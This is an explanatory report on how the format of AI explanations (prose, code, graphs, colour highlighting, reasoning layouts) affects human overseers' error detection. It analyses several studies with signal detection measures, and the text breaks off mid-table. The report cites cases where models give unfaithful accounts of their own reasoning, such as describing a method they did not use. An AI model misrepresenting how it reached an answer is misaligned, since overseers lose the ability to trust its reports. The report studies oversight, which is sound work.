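# How the format of an AI explanation affects people's ability to catch errors in it

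## What it means to catch an error in an AI's explanation

An AI system that answers a question can also explain why the answer holds or how the system reached it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, usually write their explanations in ordinary prose. The same reasoning can also appear as a short program, a diagram of boxes and arrows, a logical formula, a proof that a computer checks, or an interactive display. This form, called the explanation format, matters to overseers, the people who must decide whether an AI's output is right before anyone uses it, because explanations often contain mistakes and some formats may make them easier to see.

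Researchers test how format affects error detection by showing people sound and faulty explanations in two or more formats and counting what they catch. The counts are harder to interpret than to collect, partly because "catching an error" can mean several things and partly because a format that does better on one measure can do worse on another.

### One wrong step and three questions

Suppose a museum charges 8 euros for an adult and half that for a child. Two adults and three children arrive with a voucher for 5 euros. A language model explains what they pay:

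1. Two adults pay 2 × 8 = 16 euros.
2. A child's ticket costs half of 8, which is 4 euros.
3. Three children pay 3 × 8 = 24 euros.
4. The tickets cost 16 + 24 = 40 euros.
5. With the voucher, the family pays 40 − 5 = 35 euros.

The right price is 23 euros. The arithmetic is correct, but step 3 uses the adult price instead of the child's price calculated in step 2, and steps 4 and 5 use the resulting wrong number.

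An overseer might want to know whether the answer is right, whether the stated reasoning is sound, or whether the stated reasoning reflects how the model arrived at 35. Here the answer and the reasoning are both wrong, but one can be wrong without the other. If the model had written the same five steps and then answered 23 euros, the answer would be right and the reasoning still bad. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), an audit of AI judges that grade mathematical solutions, deliberately created such mismatches. It removed the last quarter of the reasoning from some copies of a correct solution while keeping the right answer, and in other copies it kept the reasoning but changed the final answer to a wrong one.

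Models also give correct answers with flawed reasoning when no one has set them up to do so. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) analysed 10,734 reasoning traces, the step-by-step texts that models write before their answers. Between 50 and 69 percent of the correct answers from three small models came with flawed reasoning. That share depends on the study's threshold for "flawed", and these models are far weaker than today's best. Still, *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of how well AI judges grade university-level proofs, cites evidence that advanced models also reach correct final answers through shortcuts and invented premises.

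The third question is whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what the model actually did. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. A reader who checks the answer and the method will find both correct, even though the model did not use that method. The paper's tool for tracing computations is impractical for everyday checking because it captures only a fraction of the computation, and a person needs hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words.

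Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that nobody can tell just by reading an explanation whether it is unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents how the model reached its output. Readers judge plausibility, or how convincing the explanation is, because they don't know how the model works. If they did, they would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly led to its output. It highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights, distrust the odd ones and make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works.

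An experiment in which a format helps people catch wrong answers is evidence that the format is useful, but not evidence about whether its explanations are faithful. The correctness of an answer can't be used to judge faithfulness either, because *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers across models and datasets. How to measure faithfulness is still an open problem, according to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

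Different kinds of explanation help with different questions. A reasoning trace gives the overseer steps to check, which helps them judge whether the reasoning is sound and, through that, whether the answer is correct. It is weaker evidence of what the model did, though *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes earlier findings that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to succeed. A post-hoc explanation, which a model writes after the answer to justify or assess it, can help the overseer check the answer and the reasoning, but nothing guarantees that it is faithful. Two-sided explanations, which argue both for and against the answer, mainly help the overseer judge whether the answer is correct.

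When an explanation is code, the overseer can run it. With a machine-checked proof, a computer verifies every step, and the person has to judge whether the formal specification, which states in a logical language what the proof must prove, matches what somebody wanted to know. Heatmaps and labels for a model's internal features are meant to answer the faithfulness question. They may reveal that a model relied on the wrong thing, but they do not show whether its answer is right.

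### The same information in another form

To attribute a result to format, an experimenter has to change an explanation's form while keeping its content the same. *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) makes this distinction precise. Two displays are informationally equivalent if a reader can infer everything in each from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, any inference that is quick and easy from one is equally quick and easy from the other. *Informational equivalence but computational differences?* (Waszek, 2022) recounts how Simon developed the idea in the 1970s during a dispute over whether people think in mental images.

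The numbered list of the museum calculation and a diagram of it would be informationally equivalent but computationally different. The diagram would have a box for each result and an arrow to every later box that uses it. The box holding the child's price would have no arrow leaving it, which looks odd at a glance. A reader of the list can discover the same thing only by going through steps 3 to 5 and noticing that none of them uses the 4.

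Larkin and Simon divided the work of using a display into search, recognition and inference. Search takes more work in a list because related facts may be far apart, while a diagram can put them together. Recognition depends on what the display makes explicit. For example, the peak of a curve is obvious on a graph but hard to find in a table of coordinates. They expected format to matter less for inference, which is drawing a conclusion from the facts once the reader has found and recognised them. They based this account on computer models of problem solving, not trials with people, so it explains why formats might differ but not by how much.

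In this theory, the reader's training also matters a great deal. Larkin and Simon pointed out that Serbian and Croatian are nearly the same spoken language, yet people used to one alphabet struggle with newspapers in the other. A chess expert "sees" an open file on a board where a beginner sees some empty squares. By the same logic, a program may be the clearest possible explanation for a programmer but useless to the programmer's manager, so an experiment with one group is weak evidence about the other.

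Informational equivalence is a loose standard because it ignores how long a reader takes to make the inference. A program that displays every intermediate value is equivalent to one that doesn't, because a patient reader could work them out. A summary that gives only the final price is not equivalent to the five steps, because many different mistakes lead to 35 euros and the reader cannot tell which one the model made. Experiments that compare full explanations with shortened ones therefore vary content as well as format.

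### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

The hit rate is the share of faulty explanations that a reader flags as faulty, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound explanations that the reader flags as faulty. Neither rate means much alone, because a reader who flags every explanation has a hit rate of 100 percent without being able to tell faulty explanations from sound ones.

A reader can also be right by luck when flagging an explanation as faulty. Someone who objects to the addition in step 4 of the museum example has flagged a faulty explanation without finding the error. Localisation is a stricter test because the reader must name the exact step where the error lies, though a blind guess among five steps would still be right one time in five. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) reported localisation separately. Readers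 correctly identified the step with the error 85.2 percent of the time with an interactive graph and 66.1 percent with plain text.

To separate a reader's skill from a general readiness to object, psychologists use signal detection theory, which they first applied to perception. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using it for people who oversee AI. The theory assumes that every explanation leaves the reader with some amount of suspicion. Faulty ones arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reader flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold, the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the distance of the criterion from the neutral point between them. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection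 theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. For example, 50 percent gives 0, 80 percent gives 0.84 and 10 percent gives −1.28. A d′ of 0 means that the reader cannot tell faulty explanations from sound ones. When "yes" means "this is faulty", a negative c means that the reader leans towards flagging explanations, and a positive c means that the reader leans towards accepting them.

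In an invented comparison, readers of Format A flag 80 percent of the faulty explanations and 40 percent of the sound ones, while readers of Format B flag 60 percent and 10 percent. Format A has the higher hit rate, but its d′ is about 1.09 (0.84 + 0.25) and Format B's is about 1.53 (0.25 + 1.28), so readers of Format B are better at telling faulty explanations from sound ones. They also object less readily, with a c of +0.51 compared with −0.29 for Format A. If they lowered their threshold enough to catch 80 percent of the faulty explanations, then under the theory they would flag about 24 percent of the sound ones, well below Format A's 40 percent.

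Many experiments report accuracy instead, the share of all explanations that readers judge correctly. Accuracy depends on the base rate, the share of explanations in the set that are faulty:

accuracy = base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

With half the explanations faulty, Format A scores half of 80 plus half of 60, which is 70 percent. Other base rates give other winners, even though nothing about the readers has changed:

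| Share of explanations that are faulty | Accuracy, Format A | Accuracy, Format B | Best score without reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 61% | 88.5% | 95% (accept all) |
| 50% | 70% | 75% | 50% |
| 60% | 72% | 72% | 60% (flag all) |
| 90% | 78% | 63% | 90% (flag all) |

Readers of Format B judge explanations more accurately when fewer than 60 percent are faulty, and readers of Format A do when more are. When almost none or almost all are faulty, an overseer would be more accurate accepting or rejecting them all unread than using either format. Accuracy also counts a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad, which they rarely are. Among 1,000 explanations of which 50 are faulty, readers of Format A catch 40 and wrongly flag 380, while readers of Format B catch 30 and wrongly flag 95. Whether catching ten more errors justifies 285 more false alarms depends on how much harm a missed error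 does and how much work a check takes.

Real data show the same pattern. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) asked AI models, acting as verifiers, to find steps that the researchers had removed from reasoning chains. With one set of instructions, the verifiers caught 79 percent of these omissions at a false-alarm rate of 20 percent. With instructions specifically about omissions, they caught 90 percent, but the false-alarm rate rose to 50 percent and d′ fell from about 1.65 to 1.28. The first set did improve sensitivity over a generic instruction, with which the verifiers caught only 31 percent at the same 20 percent false-alarm rate, a d′ of about 0.35.

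An explanation can also shift the criterion for reporting an error without changing detection. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models audit restaurant recommendations. They held constant each recommendation and the customer reviews that served as evidence, but varied how detailed an account of the supposed checking came with the recommendation and whether each review was labelled with the restaurant it described. Hit rates stayed between 99.3 and 100 percent. In the most susceptible model, the false-alarm rate rose from 58 to 96 percent as the account grew more detailed. Labelling the reviews sharply reduced false alarms but did not eliminate them. Measuring only hits would have missed these effects. Because the auditors were AI models and the evidence against each bad recommendation was always visible, the experiment does not show how people would respond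 or what happens when errors are better hidden.

Stanislaw and Todorov explain that d′ is free of response bias only if suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread in both groups. Researchers can test that assumption with confidence ratings, but not with simple yes-or-no answers. In a small experiment, a reader may also catch nine faulty explanations out of nine, which gives a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. A common correction adds half a hit and half a false alarm to the counts and one trial to each total, so nine out of nine becomes 9.5 out of 10. With so few trials, the correction can noticeably change the result.

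### When errors are rare

The table assumes that readers behave the same at every base rate, but people searching for a target miss it more often when it is rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when a hundredth did.

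*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer "absent", a shift of 1.80 standard deviations, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. The true shift may be smaller, because the smaller studies tended to report the most extreme effects. The shift was larger when people were told after every trial whether they had been right, feedback that many overseers never get.

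Extra reviewers may not help catch errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10 percent of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1 percent of those images, and taking the majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate further. A majority vote amplifies the typical voter's tendency, and the typical student misclassified cancerous images slightly more than half the time.

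These are all visual tasks, and reading an argument is slower and more deliberate than scanning an image. But experimenters often make a large share of their explanations faulty to collect enough data, while someone overseeing a good AI system may see one bad explanation in fifty. The hit rates in such an experiment are probably higher than that overseer's would be. A difference in d′ between two formats is more likely to carry over.

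### Injected errors and natural errors

To compute any of these measures, the experimenter has to know which explanations are faulty and, for localisation, where the error is. Experimenters usually ensure this by injecting an error into a correct explanation. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), which compares six ways to lay out reasoning, used injected errors because the mistakes that models make by themselves are hard to control across formats. The researchers put a single error into each chosen reasoning trace and verified by hand that there was no other. They could inject errors into all six layouts for arithmetic problems and reasoning puzzles, but only two layouts allowed a clean edit for questions that require facts from several documents. As a result, the study had 42 faulty traces instead of the 54 that nine problems in six layouts would have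 produced.

An experimenter who injects an error must decide whether to change the later steps to match, and this choice affects how visible the error is. If the experimenter changes step 3 of a correct museum calculation to 3 × 8 = 24 and updates steps 4 and 5, the explanation is consistent and has one wrong step. If steps 4 and 5 stay as they were, step 4 adds 12 right after step 3 has produced 24, and a reader can catch the contradiction without understanding the problem. The CoT-Pass@k audit made both kinds of edit, changing only the final answer in some copies and every occurrence of it in others. A program carries a changed value forward when it runs and prose does not, so a comparison of code with prose can become a comparison of consistent errors with inconsistent ones.

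Natural errors, the ones models make unprompted, avoid this artificiality but cause other problems. One explanation may contain several, and experts may disagree about which step went wrong first. A model that writes code also tends to make different mistakes from one that writes prose, so if readers catch more errors in the code, it may be because those errors were easier to spot.

Evidence from AI models suggests that injected errors may be a poor substitute for natural ones. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained models to recognise and correct artificial mistakes in chains of reasoning. The training hardly helped the models with their own mistakes, even when the artificial ones covered the same kinds of mistakes well, and a model that did notice its own mistake often repeated it. People may generalise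 better than these models did, but a format that helps readers notice a swapped ticket price could still do little to help them notice a false premise that the model introduced in its first line and then reasoned from correctly.

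## The same arithmetic shown as text, code and a graph

The most direct comparison of explanation formats so far is *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, which Runtao Zhou and colleagues presented at a conference on user interfaces in March 2026. They showed students solutions to school arithmetic problems as plain text, interactive text, code or a graph. Most of the solutions had one injected error. The students did worst with the plain text and best with the graph, but the format may not be the reason, because the three interactive versions also had several features that the plain text lacked.

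### One problem in four forms

One of the study's problems describes a bathroom with 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length, and asks for its area in square feet. The width is 60 inches, or 5 feet, and the length is 120 inches, or 10 feet, so the area is 50 square feet. Suppose that a solution makes one unit error, dividing by 10 instead of 12 when it converts the length to feet. As plain text, it might read:

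> The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches and the length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches. In feet, the width is 60 ÷ 12 = 5. The length is 120 ÷ 10 = 12 feet. The area of the bathroom is therefore 5 × 12 = 60 square feet.

The interactive text splits the screen. The left panel holds the problem and a short summary of its quantities (width: 10 tiles × 6 inches; length: 20 tiles × 6 inches). The right panel shows one step at a time, with buttons for moving forward and back, and each quantity keeps its own colour in both panels. The reader eventually arrives at a screen with a single step on it:

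> **Step 4.** Convert the length to feet: 120 ÷ 10 = 12 feet

The code version keeps the split screen, the summary and the colours, but writes the reasoning as pseudo-code, which looks like a program but need not run. All the lines are visible at once. As the reader plays them through, a panel shows the value of each variable:

```
Pseudo-code                             Variable panel
width_inches  = 10 * 6                  60
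length_inches = 20 * 6                  120
width_feet    = width_inches / 12       5
length_feet   = length_inches / 10      12
area          = width_feet * length_feet    60
```

The graph turns quantities into boxes and operations into arrows, running from left to right:

```
10 tiles --(x 6)--> 60 in  --(÷ 12)--> 5 ft  --\

(x)--> 60 sq ft
20 tiles --(x 6)--> 120 in --(÷ 10)--> 12 ft --/
```

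All four contain the same mistake, but they require different amounts of the searching that Larkin and Simon described. In the code and the graph, the two conversions sit one above the other, and the 10 looks wrong beside the 12. In the plain text, they are in neighbouring sentences. In the interactive text, they never appear on the same screen, so the reader has to remember the earlier divisor or know that a foot has 12 inches. This error is therefore easier to catch in the code and the graph, but a multiplication error would be about equally visible in all four.

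### Keeping the content constant

Zhou and colleagues separated the content of each solution from its presentation, because a language model that wrote the solution four times might explain the reasoning better in one format than in another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet first turned each problem and its solution into tagged text, with labels for the facts in the problem, the reasoning steps, the formulas, the calculations, the variables, the final answer and the step with the injected error. A language model then wrote a web page that had to contain the tagged content and follow the layout in a template for one of the four formats.

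The second stage still relied on a model to copy the content faithfully. The study's project page shows the tile problem in all three interactive formats. The interactive text calculates a width of 5 feet and then multiplies it by a length of 10 feet, but it omits the calculation of the length, which the code and graph include. This shortened demonstration may differ from what the students saw, but a missing step was one of the errors they had to look for, so an omission like this could have confused them.

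The faulty solutions came from a dataset that Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, had built to test whether AI models can find mistakes. They had GPT-4 rewrite correct solutions so that exactly one step contained one error of a chosen type. The nine types are calculation errors, counting errors, unit conversion errors, wrong operators (such as adding instead of multiplying), wrong formulas, values that do not match the problem, invented statements, missing steps and steps that contradict earlier ones.

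Three evaluators checked 180 of these solutions and found that 92.5 percent met the specification exactly. If the same rate holds for the 450 faulty solutions that Zhou and colleagues sampled, about 34 did not contain exactly the error their labels described. Every format used the same solutions, so these flaws should lower all the scores without favouring any one format.

Zhou and colleagues chose 50 solutions for each error type and added 50 correct ones, all with four to seven steps. The problems came from GSM8K, a widely used collection of school arithmetic problems.

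### What the students did

The researchers recruited 129 undergraduates from two US universities, all of whom had completed at least one mathematics course beyond high school. Each student worked in a classroom and saw only one format, assigned at random. The students judged ten explanations, one for each of the nine error types and one correct. If they judged an explanation incorrect, they also had to name the faulty step. They had no time limit but could not change an answer after submitting it. The researchers later dropped four students whose times looked unusually short or long, leaving 125, or about 31 per format.

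| Format | Verification accuracy | Localisation | Mean time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

Verification accuracy covers all ten explanations, including the correct one. Zhou and colleagues report that each interactive format scored higher than plain text on both accuracy and localisation, and that these differences were statistically significant. According to the abstract, the interactive formats also led to faster responses, but the differences in time were not statistically significant. They were at most 7 seconds, while individual times had a standard deviation of about 40 seconds.

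The students also rated their format on seven-point scales. The graph scored highest for understanding, spotting errors and overall satisfaction. The code scored highest for engagement, and the interactive text scored highest for whether students would want to study mathematics this way. Plain text scored poorly throughout. The project page lists 91 percent satisfaction for the graph and, contradicting the paper, the highest engagement. Each student saw only one format, so the ratings show how much students liked the format they were given, not which one they would have chosen.

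Only 57 percent of students using the code gave the step-by-step presentation a neutral or positive rating, compared with 97 percent for the graph and 82 percent for the interactive text. That may be because the code was the only interactive format that did not reveal its steps one at a time. The researchers suggest that the code's syntax also took extra effort for students who were not used to reading programs.

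### Nine faulty explanations out of ten

A student who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90 percent, more than the average in any of the four groups. Accuracy in this experiment therefore mostly reflects how often students marked wrong explanations as incorrect, with a small contribution from the one correct explanation.

The overall scores limit the possible hit rates. The graph's hit rate was between 84.0 percent, if every student using it judged the correct explanation correctly, and 95.1 percent, if every one of them got it wrong. The same calculation gives a range of 70.6 to 81.7 percent for plain text. The two ranges don't overlap, so students caught more errors with the graph than with plain text. The ranges for interactive text (78.4 to 89.6 percent) and code (80.6 to 91.7 percent) do overlap with that of plain text, so the overall scores alone don't show whether students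 caught more errors with those formats.

False alarms are harder to assess because each student saw only one correct explanation, so each format's false-alarm rate is based on about 31 judgements. If 80 percent of those judgements were right, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 14 percentage points. The experiment therefore has too few of these judgements to give a useful estimate of sensitivity, or to rule out that the interactive formats made students somewhat more willing to object.

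Localisation is the better measure here, because being ready to object does not help students find the faulty step. The gap between the graph and plain text is also larger for localisation (19 points) than for accuracy (12 points), which suggests that students using plain text more often sensed an error without locating it.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and defend it as a practical choice. Each student would have had to judge 18 explanations to cover all nine error types with equal numbers of faulty and correct ones, and the researchers worried about fatigue. They designed the ten-explanation version to take 20 to 30 minutes. But at the recorded speeds, students took about ten minutes to judge ten explanations and would have taken less than 20 to judge 18. Nor did every student need to see every error type. Each could have judged five faulty explanations and five correct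 ones, with the error types rotating across students, without making the experiment longer.

That would have left fewer judgements per error type, but the experiment had little power to compare formats on single types anyway. It found no significant difference between formats for any of the nine types. The paper concludes that the interactive formats' benefits extend across types of error. But with only about 31 yes-or-no answers per format for each type, the experiment would usually miss a real difference of 12 points, so the interactive formats may well help with some errors and not others.

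### Errors in the statistics

The paper compares the four formats using the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the students by score and checks whether the groups' average ranks are further apart than chance would explain. The result, H, is larger when the groups are further apart. The paper reports H = 13.12 for all three measures: accuracy, localisation and time. Three different measures would almost never give the same H to two decimal places, and the repetition is still there in the fourth version of the paper.

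The paper's other results indicate that 13.12 is the right H for accuracy only. For accuracy and localisation, the paper also compares each interactive format with plain text, using a statistic called U. We can roughly estimate H from these U values and the four group sizes of about 31. For accuracy, H comes to 12 or a little more, which fits 13.12. For localisation, it comes to about 17 or more, so the true result was probably stronger than the printed one. For time, 13.12 is implausible because the averages barely differ and none of the pairwise comparisons found a significant difference.

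Two of the paper's comparisons between interactive text and plain text also have problems. U counts the pairs of students, one from each group, in which the student from the first group scored higher, with a tie counting as half. It must therefore be a whole number or end in .5, but the paper gives 300.8 for localisation. For accuracy, the paper reports p = 0.047 after correcting for multiple comparisons, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the format had no effect. The reported U of 323.5 implies a p of about 0.03 before correction and about 0.08 after correcting for three comparisons, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

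The graph's advantage over plain text is large enough to hold despite these problems. The advantage of interactive text is less certain, at least for accuracy. Other slips in the paper suggest hurried editing more than a flawed experiment. For example, it describes 2,000 web pages as 300 explanations in each of four formats, but 2,000 pages would require 500 in each.

### Readers who could do the sum themselves

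GSM8K problems are meant for children in roughly grades 3 to 8. Zhou and colleagues defend using these problems to test undergraduates by arguing that checking a solution is a different task from producing one, much as reviewing code differs from writing it. They say the results apply mainly to people who understand the material.

An undergraduate can solve the tile problem in well under a minute, get 50 square feet and reject any explanation that ends in 60. For students who did this, the format would have mattered only when they went back to find the faulty step. That may be another reason why the formats differed more on localisation than on accuracy. Overseers often need an explanation because they cannot work out the answer themselves, and this experiment did not test that situation.

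### A format or a better page?

The three interactive formats share a split screen, a problem summary, coloured quantities and playback controls, all of which the plain text lacks. The graph therefore differs from the plain text in at least five ways, and the experiment can't separate the effect of drawing the reasoning as a graph from the effect of adding a summary beside it.

Comparing the interactive versions with each other is a cleaner test of format, because they mostly share these features. The graph scored 5 points higher than the interactive text on accuracy and 6 points higher on localisation. The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy between any two interactive formats, and for localisation they reported only the comparisons with plain text. The graph may well be better than the other two, but about 31 people per group is too few to establish a difference that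 small.

Readers scored 13 points higher on localisation with interactive text than with plain text, even though interactive text still presents the reasoning as written steps. Most of the graph's 19-point advantage may therefore come from features that a designer could add to ordinary prose. To test this, researchers would have to show some readers plain text with the summary and colours, and others a graph without them.

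The summary could also be less useful outside the experiment. During the study, it listed the problem's quantities correctly and the error was in a later step, so a student could catch a wrong value by comparing the two panels. In ordinary use, a model that misreads a problem might repeat the mistake in both the summary and the reasoning. The panels would then match, and the summary might falsely reassure the reader.

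Other systems that display reasoning also combine several features. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes ReasonDiag, which draws long reasoning traces as linked diagrams and runs an automatic error detector over them. Based on interviews with 16 users, the paper concludes that ReasonDiag helps people find faulty steps and their causes better than plain text does. But the detector could help just as much alongside plain text, and interviews do not measure how many errors people catch.

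*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared raw reasoning traces with two interactive displays in an experiment with 18 people. A language model divided each trace into phases and wrote labels and summaries. One display arranged these as nested blocks and the other as a timeline. People understood the model's reasoning better with either display and found it easier to follow. The experiment measured comprehension, not error detection, and the summaries alone might explain the improvement.

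Felder and colleagues had also built a graph of boxes and arrows but dropped it after a pilot with four experts. One liked how the arrows guided the eye, but the others preferred a clear reading order, and in dense traces the crossing lines made the graph no easier to use. Four experts are weak evidence, but their complaint suggests that the tile result may not hold for longer reasoning. A graph of the bathroom has about seven boxes, while reasoning models can write thousands of words about a single problem. The graph's advantage is in doubt even for shorter reasoning, because *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* compared six layouts and found the opposite.

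### Highlighting on its own

Zhou and colleagues based their colour-coding on an earlier technique, Highlighted Chain of Thought, whose developers did test it separately. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) instruct a model to repeat the question with tags around its key facts, then answer with matching tags wherever it uses one of those facts. A web page turns the tags into colours, so the reader can trace a number in the answer back to its source in the question.

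For their experiment, the researchers collected 120 answers that five language models had written in this style. Half the questions were arithmetic problems and the other half were about short passages of text. Half the answers were wrong because of natural errors. The researchers then made a copy of each answer without the tags, so that it had the same words but no colours.

Each of the 63 participants, all students, judged ten answers, which were either all highlighted or all plain. They had two minutes per answer and could not use scratch paper.

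| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers judged correctly | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 54.8% | 72.2% |
| Mean time per answer | 47.3 s | 62.4 s |

Highlighting made the students faster and more inclined to accept what they read. They rejected fewer right answers but missed 45 percent of the wrong ones, compared with 28 percent without highlights. In signal detection terms, their bias towards accepting rose from about 0.11 to 0.45 and their sensitivity fell from about 1.39 to 1.14, though these estimates are rough because they come from group averages.

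The evidence is stronger for the 17-point loss on wrong answers than for the 6-point gain on right answers. Scores varied widely between students, with standard deviations of 20 to 30 points. If the two groups were about equal in size, chance would not easily explain the loss but could easily explain the gain. The abstract nevertheless says that highlights help people recognise right answers more accurately.

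One scoring rule exaggerates the harm a little. When a student ran out of time, Nguyen and colleagues recorded the verdict as "incorrect", reasoning that someone who can't verify an answer in two minutes has little confidence in it. Students without highlights were slower and probably ran out of time more often, which would have given them some hits on wrong answers they hadn't judged. But it would also have given them false alarms on right answers, and their false-alarm rate was only 6 points higher. If timeouts were equally common on right and wrong answers, they can account for only about 3 of the 17 points.

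The wrong answers that students accepted suggest how highlighting misleads. In one passage, a kicker in an American football game scored two field goals in the fourth quarter and, a few sentences later, a third that ended the game. The model counted only two. It had highlighted the first two kicks but not the third, so the colours led readers to the evidence it had used and away from the kick it had left out. In an arithmetic problem, the model highlighted all the right facts but did not subtract one of the amounts, and the highlights could show only where the numbers came from, not that a step was missing.

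Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlighting still helps overall, because models are usually right. They weighted the students' scores by how often five models had answered correctly on 17 benchmarks, and estimate that highlights would raise accuracy by about 3 points on average. By their figures, highlighting improves accuracy when a model is right more than about 75 percent of the time, but above about 78 percent, people would be even more accurate if they accepted every answer unread. If a model gave 1,000 answers and 900 were right, students with highlights would reject about 50 fewer right answers than students without them, but would miss 17 more of the 100 wrong ones. For an overseer whose job is to catch mistakes, the extra missed errors probably outweigh the benefit, and the researchers warn that highlighting can create false confidence in medicine, law and finance.

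Colour therefore seems to have made people worse at catching errors in one experiment, yet every format that improved error detection in the other used colour. This could be because the colours in Zhou and colleagues' formats followed each quantity through the calculation, or because their errors were artificial. Colour may also have done some harm in their experiment, but the summary and the step-by-step display more than made up for it. Testing the interactive text without colour would have shown whether this was so.

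## Six ways of laying out written reasoning

A designer can also reorganise reasoning in ordinary text, for example by opening with a plan or splitting the problem into questions. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, September 2026) compared six such layouts. Readers did best with plain step-by-step text, the format that came last in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Slightly more of them, however, preferred a layout with a plan to the step-by-step text. Each layout received only a few dozen judgements. A later experiment with database queries suggests that splitting a problem up can help people catch many more errors.

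### One problem in six layouts

Suppose a baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each, sells 15 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 3. How many bags does she fill?

| Layout | How the reasoning might look |
|---|---|
| Bare answer | 3 bags. |
| Plain steps | Four trays of 6 make 24 rolls. After the sale, 24 − 15 = 9 are left. They fill 9 ÷ 3 = 3 bags. |
| Majority vote | Chain A: 24 − 15 = 9, and 9 ÷ 3 = 3. Chain B: 24 rolls would fill 8 bags, and the sale took 5 bags' worth, so 3. Chain C: 24 ÷ 3 = 8. Most common answer: 3. |
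| Plan, then solution | Plan: find the number baked, subtract the number sold, divide by the bag size. Solution: 4 × 6 = 24; 24 − 15 = 9; 9 ÷ 3 = 3. |
| Ordered subproblems | How many rolls did she bake? 4 × 6 = 24. How many are left? She baked 24, so 24 − 15 = 9. How many bags do they fill? 9 ÷ 3 = 3. |
| Reusable template | Problem type: packing what remains. Template: packages = (made − removed) ÷ package size. Here: (24 − 15) ÷ 3 = 3. |

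Each layout comes from a prompting technique that researchers developed to improve models' answers, not to help people check them. Lim and colleagues produced plain steps by telling GPT-5 to think step by step. For the majority vote, they sampled five chains of reasoning and took the most common answer. For subproblems, GPT-5 listed up to six questions and then answered them in order, with a reminder of the earlier answers. For the last layout, GPT-5 drew on a library that started with 21 templates, all for types of mathematical problem. A third of the study's problems, however, were questions about documents.

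GPT-5 wrote each of the six layouts from scratch, so they differ in length, wording and detail as well as structure, as Lim and colleagues acknowledge. Zhou and colleagues instead put the same tagged solution into every format.

### Fifty readers and nine problems

The problems came from three benchmarks: GSM8K, which contains school arithmetic problems; HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles; and BIG-Bench Hard, which includes puzzles about dates and logical order. Of 140 candidates, the researchers kept the 27 that GPT-5 had answered correctly in all six layouts, nine from each benchmark. They used nine of the 27 to test error detection, and injected errors into 42 of the resulting traces.

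The analysis covers 50 people recruited in university classes. Each person saw three problems from one benchmark, with each problem shown in all six layouts in random order. The first problem tested whether people could follow the structure of the reasoning, the second whether they could find errors, and the third how much they trusted the reasoning. In the second problem, only some layouts contained an error, and participants chose the faulty step, "no error" or "I cannot determine".

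The paper's main table gives only percentages, but its appendix has the counts. The last column below is recalculated from them.

| Layout | Hit rate | False alarms | Localisation, as reported | Localisation, out of all faulty traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 25/26 (96.2%) | 3/24 (12.5%) | 15/25 (60.0%) | 15/26 (57.7%) |
| Plain steps | 22/24 (91.7%) | 2/26 (7.7%) | 21/22 (95.5%) | 21/24 (87.5%) |
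| Majority vote | 43/46 (93.5%) | 13/104 (12.5%) | 30/41 (73.2%) | 30/46 (65.2%) |
| Plan, then solution | 23/24 (95.8%) | 5/26 (19.2%) | 12/21 (57.1%) | 12/24 (50.0%) |
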